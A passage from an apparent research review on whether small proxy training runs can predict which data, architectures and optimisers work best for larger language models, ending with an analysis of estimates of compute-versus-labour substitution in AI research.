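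On two maths tests, the small runs predicted which target model would solve more problems only about as well as guessing, whichever measure was used, perhaps because models with a billion parameters solve so few problems that their order is mostly noise. The small runs could still predict, for more than 80% of pairs, which target model would give the correct solution a higher probability.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tried to predict reasoning performance with a method they call rBridge. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each test question, and the researchers measure the small model's loss on that text. They give more weight to tokens the frontier model was more confident about, since these tend to be essential steps rather than formatting.

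With the rBridge measure, models of 3.7 million to 97.9 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on DataDecide's data recipes for a target model of 1.2 billion parameters. The best of five other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match that. This result covers two fairly easy tests, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the target model's scores on harder tests were too noisy to rank the recipes.

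The study's evidence for larger targets is of a different kind. Koh and colleagues compared models of 1 billion, 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same source of text, and measured them every 250 billion tokens, up to 3,750 billion. They then fitted curves to predict a large model's score on six tests from a measurement of the small model after the same number of tokens. The table shows how well the curves fitted.

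| Measurement of the 1-billion-parameter model | Average R², 13-billion target | Average R², 32-billion target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same loss with rBridge's weights | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Nearly all of rBridge's improvement over accuracy comes from using well-written reasoning, and the weights add little. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy tended to fall with more training, while the large models' accuracy rose. But these experiments varied the amount of training text and not its source, so they show that rBridge can track a model's progress, but not whether it can be used to pick the better of two datasets.

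Koh and colleagues compared only two datasets at a larger size, using 7-billion-parameter target models trained on a trillion tokens. Predictions from the 1-billion-parameter models ranked the two datasets correctly on all five tests, but two of those results are weak evidence. On MATH500, the target models scored 2.8% and 3.6%, a difference of four problems out of 500. On a version of MMLU Pro, which usually offers ten answers, they scored about 10%, roughly what guessing would give.

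The smallest useful runs so far come from Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They also use worked solutions from a stronger model, but they test 80 ways of scoring how well the small model follows them. One score measures how often the solution's next token is among the small model's five most probable, with more weight on common tokens. With runs that used about 0.001% of the target's compute, this score had a decision accuracy above 85% on DataDecide's recipes. Ranking by ordinary test accuracy required about 10,000 times as much compute.

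Patel and colleagues picked this score from the 80 after seeing how each did on the same 25 recipes, so the winner's curse probably inflates the result. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models on reasoning tests, suggests how much selection can matter. The best single score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the true order when they chose it using all the answers, but 0.54 when they chose it on some tests and checked it on others. They say they have not shown that their method can select data for hard reasoning tasks, because they know of no collection like DataDecide for them.

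### Irregular trends and lucky seeds

A measure that works at one size can fail at another if the ability it measures does not grow steadily with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. On 18 (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

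Conclusions about data could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama corpus seemed better than the C4 corpus when they measured loss on text from C4, but worse when they measured it on program code. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues conclude that small runs have limited power to predict the effects of data choices, because models with equal loss reliably have equal abilities only if they were trained on the same data.

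That conclusion is fair for forecasts of a large model's score, but choosing data only requires ranking the datasets correctly. DataDecide's rankings from runs of a single size were right for about 80% of pairs, and its fitted trends did no better. The 39% figure also comes from one set of experiments, and results can change with the setup. CommonsenseQA, for instance, had an irregular trend in that study but a smooth one in DataDecide, which used a different number of answer choices.

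Chance can also determine whether a small model acquires an ability at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. They used 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump in performance.

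They found the same split in language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset some of the last layers to random values 80 times and trained each resulting copy further on news articles and MMLU questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the text, some models with 500 million parameters scored near zero because they had not relearned how to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around that level or higher.

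The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured probabilities instead of accuracy, so probability measures cannot fully remove the problem. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps to the moment in training when a model learns which earlier tokens to draw on for a task. Its experiments used language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

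Repeating runs with different seeds reduces this kind of noise, but three seeds are too few. Suppose that recipe A produces an ability in 60% of small runs and recipe B in 40%. With three runs of each, B has more successes than A 18% of the time, and the two tie 28% of the time. A group that cares about such an ability should either do many more runs to compare how often each recipe produces it, or use models large enough to acquire it reliably.

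### The smallest size with good evidence

The table compares the smallest runs that gave good rankings with the targets they predicted. Public estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 above 10²⁶ operations, so the last column uses 10²⁶ as a low estimate for frontier runs in 2026. The compute figures come from the rule for estimating training compute.

| Comparison | Smallest runs with good results | Share of target compute | Target's operations | Frontier run compared with target |
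|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 recipes by test accuracy (Magnusson and colleagues) | 150 million parameters | 1.9% | 7 × 10²⁰ | 140,000 times larger |
| The same recipes by probability measures, on five tests | about 10 million | 0.01% | 7 × 10²⁰ | 140,000 times larger |
| Mixtures of 24 topics (Chen and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.02% | 6 × 10²⁰ | 170,000 times larger |
| Ten training sets by loss (Khaddaj and colleagues) | 57 million | 0.6% | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million times larger |
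| Two datasets on reasoning tests (Koh and colleagues) | 1 billion | 14% | 4 × 10²² | 2,400 times larger |

If the target model has about a billion parameters, a group can rank clearly different datasets using models of 10 million to 15 million parameters, provided it measures probabilities and cares about general knowledge, common sense or simple programming. If it ranks by test accuracy, it needs models of about 150 million. The 4-million-parameter runs of Patel and colleagues may turn out to be enough, but someone first has to test their score on recipes that weren't used to choose it. The experiments do not establish a minimum size for hard reasoning or for repeated text.

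None of these minimums comes from a target model near the frontier. Even Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took more than 800 times as much compute as a DataDecide target. A frontier developer can reasonably use very small runs to discard the worst recipes, since a large gap between two datasets is less likely to reverse at larger scale. To choose among the best few, it would have to compare some of them at much larger sizes. The only published comparison in the table beyond about a billion parameters involves just two datasets.

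## How small can a run be when choosing how to build or train a model?

Choosing an architecture or an optimiser is in one respect easier than choosing data, because the group can train every candidate on the same text and compare their losses directly. But a survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer found that scaling laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that most such models were badly tuned, and that well-tuned models with 4 million parameters can be informative.

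### Poor tuning can hide a scaling law

They trained language models of seven sizes, doubling from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on educational web pages. For each run they drew seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, used the 67 million and 134 million parameter models to guide their own decisions, and kept the 268 million parameter models for the final test. They repeated the fit with smaller hyperparameter searches to see how much tuning it needed.

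| Settings tried at each size | Scaling law fitted to the best runs |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but predicts larger models poorly |
| 256 | Predicts larger models accurately |

Other choices mattered less than the number of settings per size. Researchers disagree about which parameters to count, but all six ways of counting gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. The law was recognisable even without this step, but not with four settings per size.

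Small models need so many tries because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that at least one of M random settings lands in a region that fills a share p of the search space is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Four tries at 134 million parameters therefore succeed 73% of the time, compared with 28% for four tries at 4 million. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 tries. The standard of 0.1 bits per character is also loose. At about four characters per token, it equals nearly 0.3 nats of loss per token, far more than the difference between two good optimisers.

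This also biases the fitted curve. If a group tries the same few settings at every size, the smallest models end up furthest from their best loss, so the curve falls too steeply and the forecast for large models is too optimistic. The bias may not cancel out when the group compares two methods, because one may be harder to tune. A method that needs careful tuning will look worse than it is in small models, then seem to improve with scale as tuning gets easier.

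The figure of 256 depends on how the search is done. Lourie and colleagues sampled at random from ranges that included many hopeless settings, so a group that starts from settings known to work for similar models should need fewer. The group still has to search as carefully for the new method as for the old one, and it will know less about where to start with the new one.

### One comparison can take hundreds of runs

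If we can learn so little from a single setting, it makes sense to count a whole search over settings as one small experiment. A budget of 10,000 runs at one small size covers 10,000 ideas if each idea needs one run, but only 39 if each needs 256 settings.

The searches are affordable because small runs need so little compute. A billion-parameter run uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters, and each doubling of the small model divides that number by four. Trying 256 settings at each of the four fitted sizes therefore takes

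256/65,536 + 256/16,384 + 256/4,096 + 256/1,024 ≈ 0.33

or a third of a single billion-parameter run, for 1,024 runs in total. Three quarters of that compute goes to the 34-million-parameter models. A group that has to tune both the old method and the new one would use two thirds of a billion-parameter run on the comparison, and it can reuse the old method's results the next time.

A single untuned run at 34 million parameters is a poor experiment. It can be better to do a thousand well-chosen runs up to that size, which together can use less compute than one run that many groups would call small.

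### Why loss can stand in for ability

Loss is useful here only if a lower loss leads to a more capable model. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. This held across model sizes, hyperparameters, architectures and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens.

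One explanation is that as models get better at predicting a particular body of text, they pick up skills in roughly the same order whatever their design, so a model's loss shows how far through that sequence it is. Changing the architecture or optimiser alters how much compute the model needs to get there. Loss is a less dependable guide when choosing between datasets because changing the data changes the sequence itself.

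Scores on some tests rise irregularly as loss falls, so a lower loss does not guarantee a higher score on every test. But a group choosing between two architectures can compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, without predicting scores. If one architecture needs less compute at every loss, it also needs less to reach every ability that goes with those losses.

A group can check the link between loss and test accuracy with its own small models, since testing a finished model takes little compute. The group needs tests on which small models do better than guessing, such as ARC Easy. Lourie and colleagues plotted test accuracy against loss for two architectures at several sizes, and all the points followed a common trend.

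### Where to put the normalisation layers

Those two architectures were pre-norm and post-norm, which place the normalisation layers before or after each block of computation. The original 2017 Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, was post-norm. Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli switched to pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable. In 2019, Toan Nguyen and Julian Salazar found that pre-norm worked better in most settings, but post-norm worked better for translation between languages with plenty of data. Ruibin Xiong and colleagues settled the question only in 2020, by showing mathematically that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training.

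Lourie and colleagues asked whether small runs could have answered the question sooner. They fit scaling laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters, then checked them on models with 134 million. They tried 128 settings for pre-norm models at each size. Post-norm models were harder to tune, so they tried about 512 settings at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Together, the 1,535 runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, and 86% of that compute went to the largest size.

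At these sizes, pre-norm had a lower loss and was much easier to tune. At 134 million parameters, the best half of pre-norm settings had losses that followed the pattern expected near an optimum, compared with only the best tenth of post-norm settings. Many post-norm runs stayed clustered at a worse loss even as the models grew.

It remained unclear which design would do better in much larger models. Post-norm overtook pre-norm in the extrapolation only if each design had its own irreducible loss. The results at 134 million parameters could not settle whether each did, because fits with separate and shared irreducible losses predicted them about equally well. Post-norm's curve was also less accurate, and Lourie and colleagues think more tuning would probably improve it, so part of post-norm's deficit may have come from poor tuning.

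Choosing pre-norm was sensible on this evidence, but Lourie and colleagues also knew which design the field had adopted. A group choosing between the designs in 2018 would have had the same two curves but less reason to trust one over the other. The experiment is good evidence that small runs can find a practical advantage, but weaker evidence that they can show which design is better at frontier scale.

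The advantage of pre-norm is greatest in deep networks, which are usually large. Lourie and colleagues varied the number of layers from 2 to 48 at every size, so some of their small models were deep. This approach is worth copying when a group suspects that a particular feature of large models matters for an idea, because the group can sometimes build that feature into a small model.

### An optimiser whose advantage shrank

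Muon is one of the optimisers that Wen and colleagues compared with AdamW. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, using that parameter's recent gradients. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions and an amount of stretching along each. Muon keeps the directions of the proposed adjustment but makes the amounts of stretching equal, so that a few directions don't dominate the step.

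Poor tuning of AdamW accounts for much of the speedup that earlier papers claimed for Muon and other new optimisers, which they said trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of the papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. The best settings also differed widely between optimisers. For example, weight decay worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser.

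After careful tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest optimisers all worked on whole matrices, as Muon does, and their advantage shrank as the models grew.

| Parameters | Approximate speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 |
| 300 million to 520 million | 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, Muon only) | slightly below 1 |

A group that tested only the smallest size would expect to save 29% of its training tokens, but the saving at 1.2 billion parameters was about 9%. At that size, the lower loss no longer produced better test scores. AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten tests and Muon 67.0%, a gap too small to mean much.

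The best optimiser also depended on the length of training. Muon was best for models trained on up to about 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap, another matrix-based optimiser, overtook it in longer runs. Losses partway through a run were also misleading, because the loss curves of different optimisers can cross as the learning rate falls. A small run therefore has to match the planned large one in tokens per parameter, and the group has to let it finish.

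### Did the advantage really shrink?

The settings for the larger models may have caused some of the decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with Muon, Soap and an older matrix-based optimiser, Shampoo. They scaled the learning rate so that each step would change a layer's output by about the same amount whatever the layer's width, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. All three optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. Without this scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

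Their explanation for such sensitivity is that loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^−α, then for small changes

relative change in compute ≈ (1/α) × relative change in loss

They cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, which makes a 2% difference in loss equivalent to about 40% of the compute. At a loss of 3, a speedup of 1.4 lowers the loss by about 0.05 and a speedup of 1.1 lowers it by about 0.014. An error of less than 0.04 in Muon's loss at the largest size would therefore be enough to make a speedup of 1.4 look like 1.1, or the reverse.

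Wen and colleagues checked the settings they had extrapolated to 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. A full search at that size improved AdamW's loss by no more than 0.003. They also retuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew. For Muon they retuned only the learning rate, because one value of weight decay had worked well enough across the smaller models. If that value stopped working at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's advantage would seem to shrink.

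*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, points in that direction. Because of normalisation layers, the loss depends on the direction of many weight matrices but hardly at all on their size. How far a training step turns a matrix depends on the size of the step relative to the size of the matrix. Weight decay controls this ratio indirectly by keeping the matrix from growing, whereas the paper's method, Hyperball, holds the size of the matrix and the size of each update constant. The learning rate then sets how far each step turns the matrix, and the best learning rate varied by a factor of only 1.4 across a wide range of widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the usual method.

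With ordinary weight decay, Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. With Hyperball it was 20% to 30% faster, and the advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That result comes from a single pair of runs with hand-picked settings, but it goes against the earlier forecast that Muon would fall behind at around 7 billion.

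Muon without Hyperball has done better than AdamW in still larger runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports lower training loss and fewer spikes with Muon than with AdamW. The study includes a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for any one token, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon's lead was clearest with large batches, where AdamW became unstable. The extrapolation from 1.2 billion parameters therefore seems to have been wrong about which optimiser would win, at least for the training methods developers now use.

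The result can also depend on whether methods are compared on equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon won every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW won on language when training time was equal, because the standard implementation of Muon took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues had compared optimizers by tokens instead, since good implementations can keep the extra computation per step below 10%. Small runs with an unoptimized implementation may therefore underrate a method that engineers could speed up later.

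The decline that Wen and colleagues measured was real for the recipe they tested, but part of the transfer error came from the recipe's rule for changing the settings as models grow. If an advantage shrinks with model size, a group should retune at the largest size its budget allows before dropping the idea.

### Improvements that grow with scale

The opposite pattern may account for most of the field's past progress. By one well-known estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible.

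The researchers began with a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, the normalisation or the way the model represents word order. For each change, they measured how it affected the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements reduced that compute by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM architecture with the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. A group that tests many ideas separately in small runs and multiplies the gains will overestimate the combined gain.

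Gundlach and colleagues then varied model size, training Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context window. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

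The gap widens because the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose that, after subtracting the irreducible loss, the old method's loss falls as A × C^−a and the new method's as B × C^−b. The new method matches the old one's loss at compute C while using less by a factor of

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, so one small size is enough to measure it. If b is larger, the gain grows without limit. With a = 0.07 and b = 0.10, for example, it grows in proportion to C^0.3. A researcher relying on a small run at 0.01% of frontier scale would then reject a method that needs twice as much compute as its rival at that size, even though it would need only about an eighth as much at frontier scale.

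Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a gain of a factor of 352. The only other gain they found to depend on scale came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. That gain was a factor of 3.7 in 2023, though the two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested. The remaining inventions contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain since 2012 may have been a factor of about 20.

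These totals are much less certain than the measurements. The extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude in compute, and the factor of 352 depends on a small difference between two exponents. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25% larger or smaller. It is harder to rule out that better settings for LSTMs would narrow the gap with Transformers or change its slope, because nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and they mainly tuned the learning rate. Poor settings in larger models can look like a worse scaling law, as happened with Muon.

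In the same study, updating four parts of an early Transformer to modern standards hardly changed the exponent, and neither did choosing between Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, and a simpler optimiser. A small run can measure such improvements well because their value is about the same at every size, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, these improvements mattered least.

Small runs would have been enough to identify the Transformer as better, because it was already far ahead at the smallest sizes, but they would have led researchers to badly underestimate its advantage. That error is harmless when the choice is between a Transformer and an LSTM, but it can lead to a mistake when a group ranks many ideas and can pursue only a few. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms harm small models but help large ones.

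*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. Beyond that limit, further algorithmic improvements have no effect until someone trains a larger model. Researchers then could not tell a great idea from a useless one at small scale, however much they tuned or repeated their runs.

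### When two or three sizes are enough

Tuning and repetition make the measurement at one size more accurate, but measuring how the effect changes with size requires runs at two or more sizes. The next table lists three hypothetical ideas and the factor by which each reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

| Run size (share of a frontier run) | Gain that shrinks | Constant gain | Gain that grows |
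|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.01% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Even perfect measurements at 0.01% of frontier scale would rank the three ideas in exactly the wrong order. Adding measurements at 0.0001% would fix this, because the trend across sizes is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extending it to frontier scale gives the right ranking.

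Suppose the group can measure each gain only to within about 10%. With runs at 0.0001% and 0.01%, its forecasts for the frontier would typically be off by a factor of 1.4. The group could then tell the growing gain from the shrinking one, but not the shrinking gain from the constant one. If the larger runs were at 1% instead, the forecasts would typically be off by a factor of 1.2, and the group could usually put all three gains in order.

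Measuring a gain to within 10% requires knowing the difference in loss to within about 0.015 when the loss is 3, according to the relation between loss and compute that Qiu and colleagues use. Trying a handful of random settings at each size would be far too imprecise. Wen and colleagues tuned until the next improvement in loss would be below 0.003. That was accurate enough to detect a speedup falling from 1.4 to 1.1, if the settings were equally good at every size.

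Two sizes are not enough to tell whether the trend is straight, so a third is a valuable check. Lourie and colleagues used the 134-million-parameter models this way in their normalisation experiment. If the result at the third size differs from the forecast, the group should check the tuning at that size before doubting the trend. Wen and colleagues had four sizes, and a more thorough search for Muon's settings at the largest would have been more useful than a fifth size.

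The method fails when the effect appears only above the largest size the group can test, or when the trend changes above that size. Small runs would have supported Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules equally well at any number of sizes within the range where the two agree. A group can reduce this risk by asking why an idea should work. For instance, there was reason to expect Transformers to gain more from scale than LSTMs, because an LSTM's fixed-size memory limits what it can carry forward.

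Models of 4 million to 34 million parameters can be large enough to test a change whose gain is about the same at every size, with a few hundred settings tried at each size. If the gain depends on size, the evidence supports no fixed minimum. The Muon comparisons were still misleading at 1.2 billion parameters, and only runs at 8 billion and above showed that the forecast was wrong.

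## Does the smallest useful run grow as frontier models grow?

The experiments on data, architectures and optimisers each show how small a run could be and still be informative for one target size, but frontier models keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The smallest run that is informative about this year's frontier model may therefore not be informative about next year's.

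Under the fixed-size hypothesis, the smallest useful run does not grow, because how well a small run predicts a frontier run depends on the small run's absolute size. A run of 10²⁰ operations would predict a frontier run of 10²⁷ operations as well as it predicts one of 10²⁶. Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis, accuracy depends on the ratio between the two runs, so the smallest useful run grows tenfold when frontier runs do. The table compares the two hypotheses for a group whose research compute equals one frontier run and whose smallest informative run is now 0.1% of that.

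| Change | Useful runs if their size is fixed | Useful runs if their fraction is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frontier runs grow tenfold, research compute does not | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both grow tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Research compute grows tenfold, frontier runs do not | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The smallest informative run may grow with frontier compute, but less than proportionally. Suppose its size is proportional to frontier compute raised to a power κ. Then κ is 0 under the fixed-size hypothesis and 1 under the fixed-fraction hypothesis. If κ were 0.5, a tenfold increase in frontier compute would make the smallest informative run about three times as large.

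The answer probably also differs between ideas. An idea whose gain is the same at every scale needs no larger test when the frontier moves. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers grew with compute, so a single small run understates the gain at the frontier by more each year. A ladder of small runs can track such a trend, and if the trend stays straight, forecasting further ahead takes only moderately more runs. For example, if the three run sizes are 0.0001%, 0.001% and 0.01% of frontier compute and the frontier moves ten times further away, the leverage formula gives about 43% more runs at each size to keep the noise in the forecast constant. If the trend bends somewhere above the ladder, more runs at the same sizes won't help, and the ladder needs larger runs.

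### Two models of the same 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to learn about this from what AI companies buy. They count experiments like this:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Training compute is the compute a company uses to train its frontier models, and x is how many times more useful experiments it can run by extrapolating from smaller runs. If the company can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000, and research compute equal to one frontier run allows 1,000 useful experiments instead of one.

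Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis, x is constant. If useful runs had a fixed size instead, x would rise in proportion to training compute, the two would cancel, and only total research compute would matter. Whitfill and Wu estimate both versions. Their baseline, the raw-compute model, corresponds to a fixed size, and their frontier-experiments model corresponds to a fixed fraction.

In both models they estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute or experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for a lack of the other input, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

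Nobody can observe the elasticity directly, but a company's purchases give a clue. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research for the least money will shift towards compute, and it will shift further if compute is a good replacement for people. With e for the elasticity, the raw-compute model gives:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + e × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

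In the frontier-experiments model, the company is buying experiments, and the price of each one rises with training compute. That adds a term:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + e × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − e) × ln(training compute)

Whitfill and Wu fitted both equations to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, none later than 2024. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price per operation of the chips each company was probably using. They took training compute from a list of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

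The raw-compute model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The frontier-experiments model gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can give very different elasticities, depending on whether we measure research compute in operations or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose, as an invented example, that wages and staff stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and both the size of training runs and the company's research compute grow a hundredfold. Measured in operations, compute costs a tenth as much and the company uses a hundred times as much per worker, which is a strong response, with an elasticity of 2. If we count near-frontier experiments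 instead, each one takes a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many per worker as before, so the elasticity is zero.

Choosing between 2.58 and −0.10 therefore mostly means choosing between the two hypotheses, which Whitfill and Wu had to do before looking at the data. They mention one reason to doubt the raw-compute model. If it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate, but the estimate collapses. This test would be better if they had measured research compute separately instead of calculating it from training compute. Because they calculated it this way, training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and adding it could change the estimate even if the raw-compute model were right.

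They also repeated the estimates on parts of the data and with a different way of calculating compute prices.

| Data | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the frontier-experiments model. For the raw-compute model, however, the last row falls below 1, so even someone who accepts the fixed-size hypothesis cannot be confident that labour replaces compute easily. They also note that the data cover few companies and involve a good deal of guesswork, and that something else may have driven both prices and purchases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both later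 co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

### The assumption about research compute

Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. They assumed that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, which is the ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is always x ÷ 3. The frontier-experiments model is supposed to explain how companies trade experiments against labour, but this assumption holds the number of experiments constant from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a note that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. With research compute tied to training compute, the equation can explain only headcount. The −0.10 then means that staff numbers barely varied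 with relative wages among company-years with the same training compute.

A trend in the true ratio of research to training compute could change the estimate a lot. Suppose that, at a given level of training compute, this ratio doubled whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute. Correcting for that would raise the estimate by 1, from −0.10 to 0.90.

More recent figures seem to contradict the one-third ratio. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest of that spending was therefore 9.4, 7.1 and 3.4 times the spending on final runs, respectively. OpenAI's ratio is 28 times the one Whitfill and Wu used for the same company and year.

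Most of the gap comes from definitions. According to Epoch AI, press reports gave $3 billion for "training" compute and $1 billion for "research" compute, with the research figure spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute as used in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated the two categories, so Epoch AI added them together. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately, using chip count and run length for GPT-4.5 and estimated training compute for the other models.

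| What counts as research, and what as training | Research | Training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported categories | $1 billion | $3 billion | 0.33 |
| The same, with research compute counted when used | $2 billion | $3 billion | 0.67 |
| All other development, and final runs of released models | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 9.4 |

So the two ratios describe the same spending. Final runs of released models made up less than half of what OpenAI called training, and the rest probably included test runs and models it never released.

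The last row fits Whitfill and Wu's formula better, because their training compute comes from a list of finished models. If useful runs are 0.1% of frontier size, a ratio of 0.33 allows 333 of them and a ratio of 9.4 allows 9,400. The 9,400 figure is too high, because the $4.5 billion also covered work such as generating synthetic data, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

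The estimated elasticities, however, would be the same if the true ratio were 9.4 everywhere, because a constant multiple changes only the constant term of the equation. They would also be the same if the ratio differed between companies but stayed fixed within each one, since Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant. Only changes in a company's ratio over time would affect the estimates, and Denain and Wu have a single period for each company, so their data can't show such changes.

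OpenAI's ratio probably rose in 2025, and with it the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development compute spending was set to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. This was after the period covered by Whitfill and Wu's data, but it makes a constant ratio over the previous decade harder to believe.

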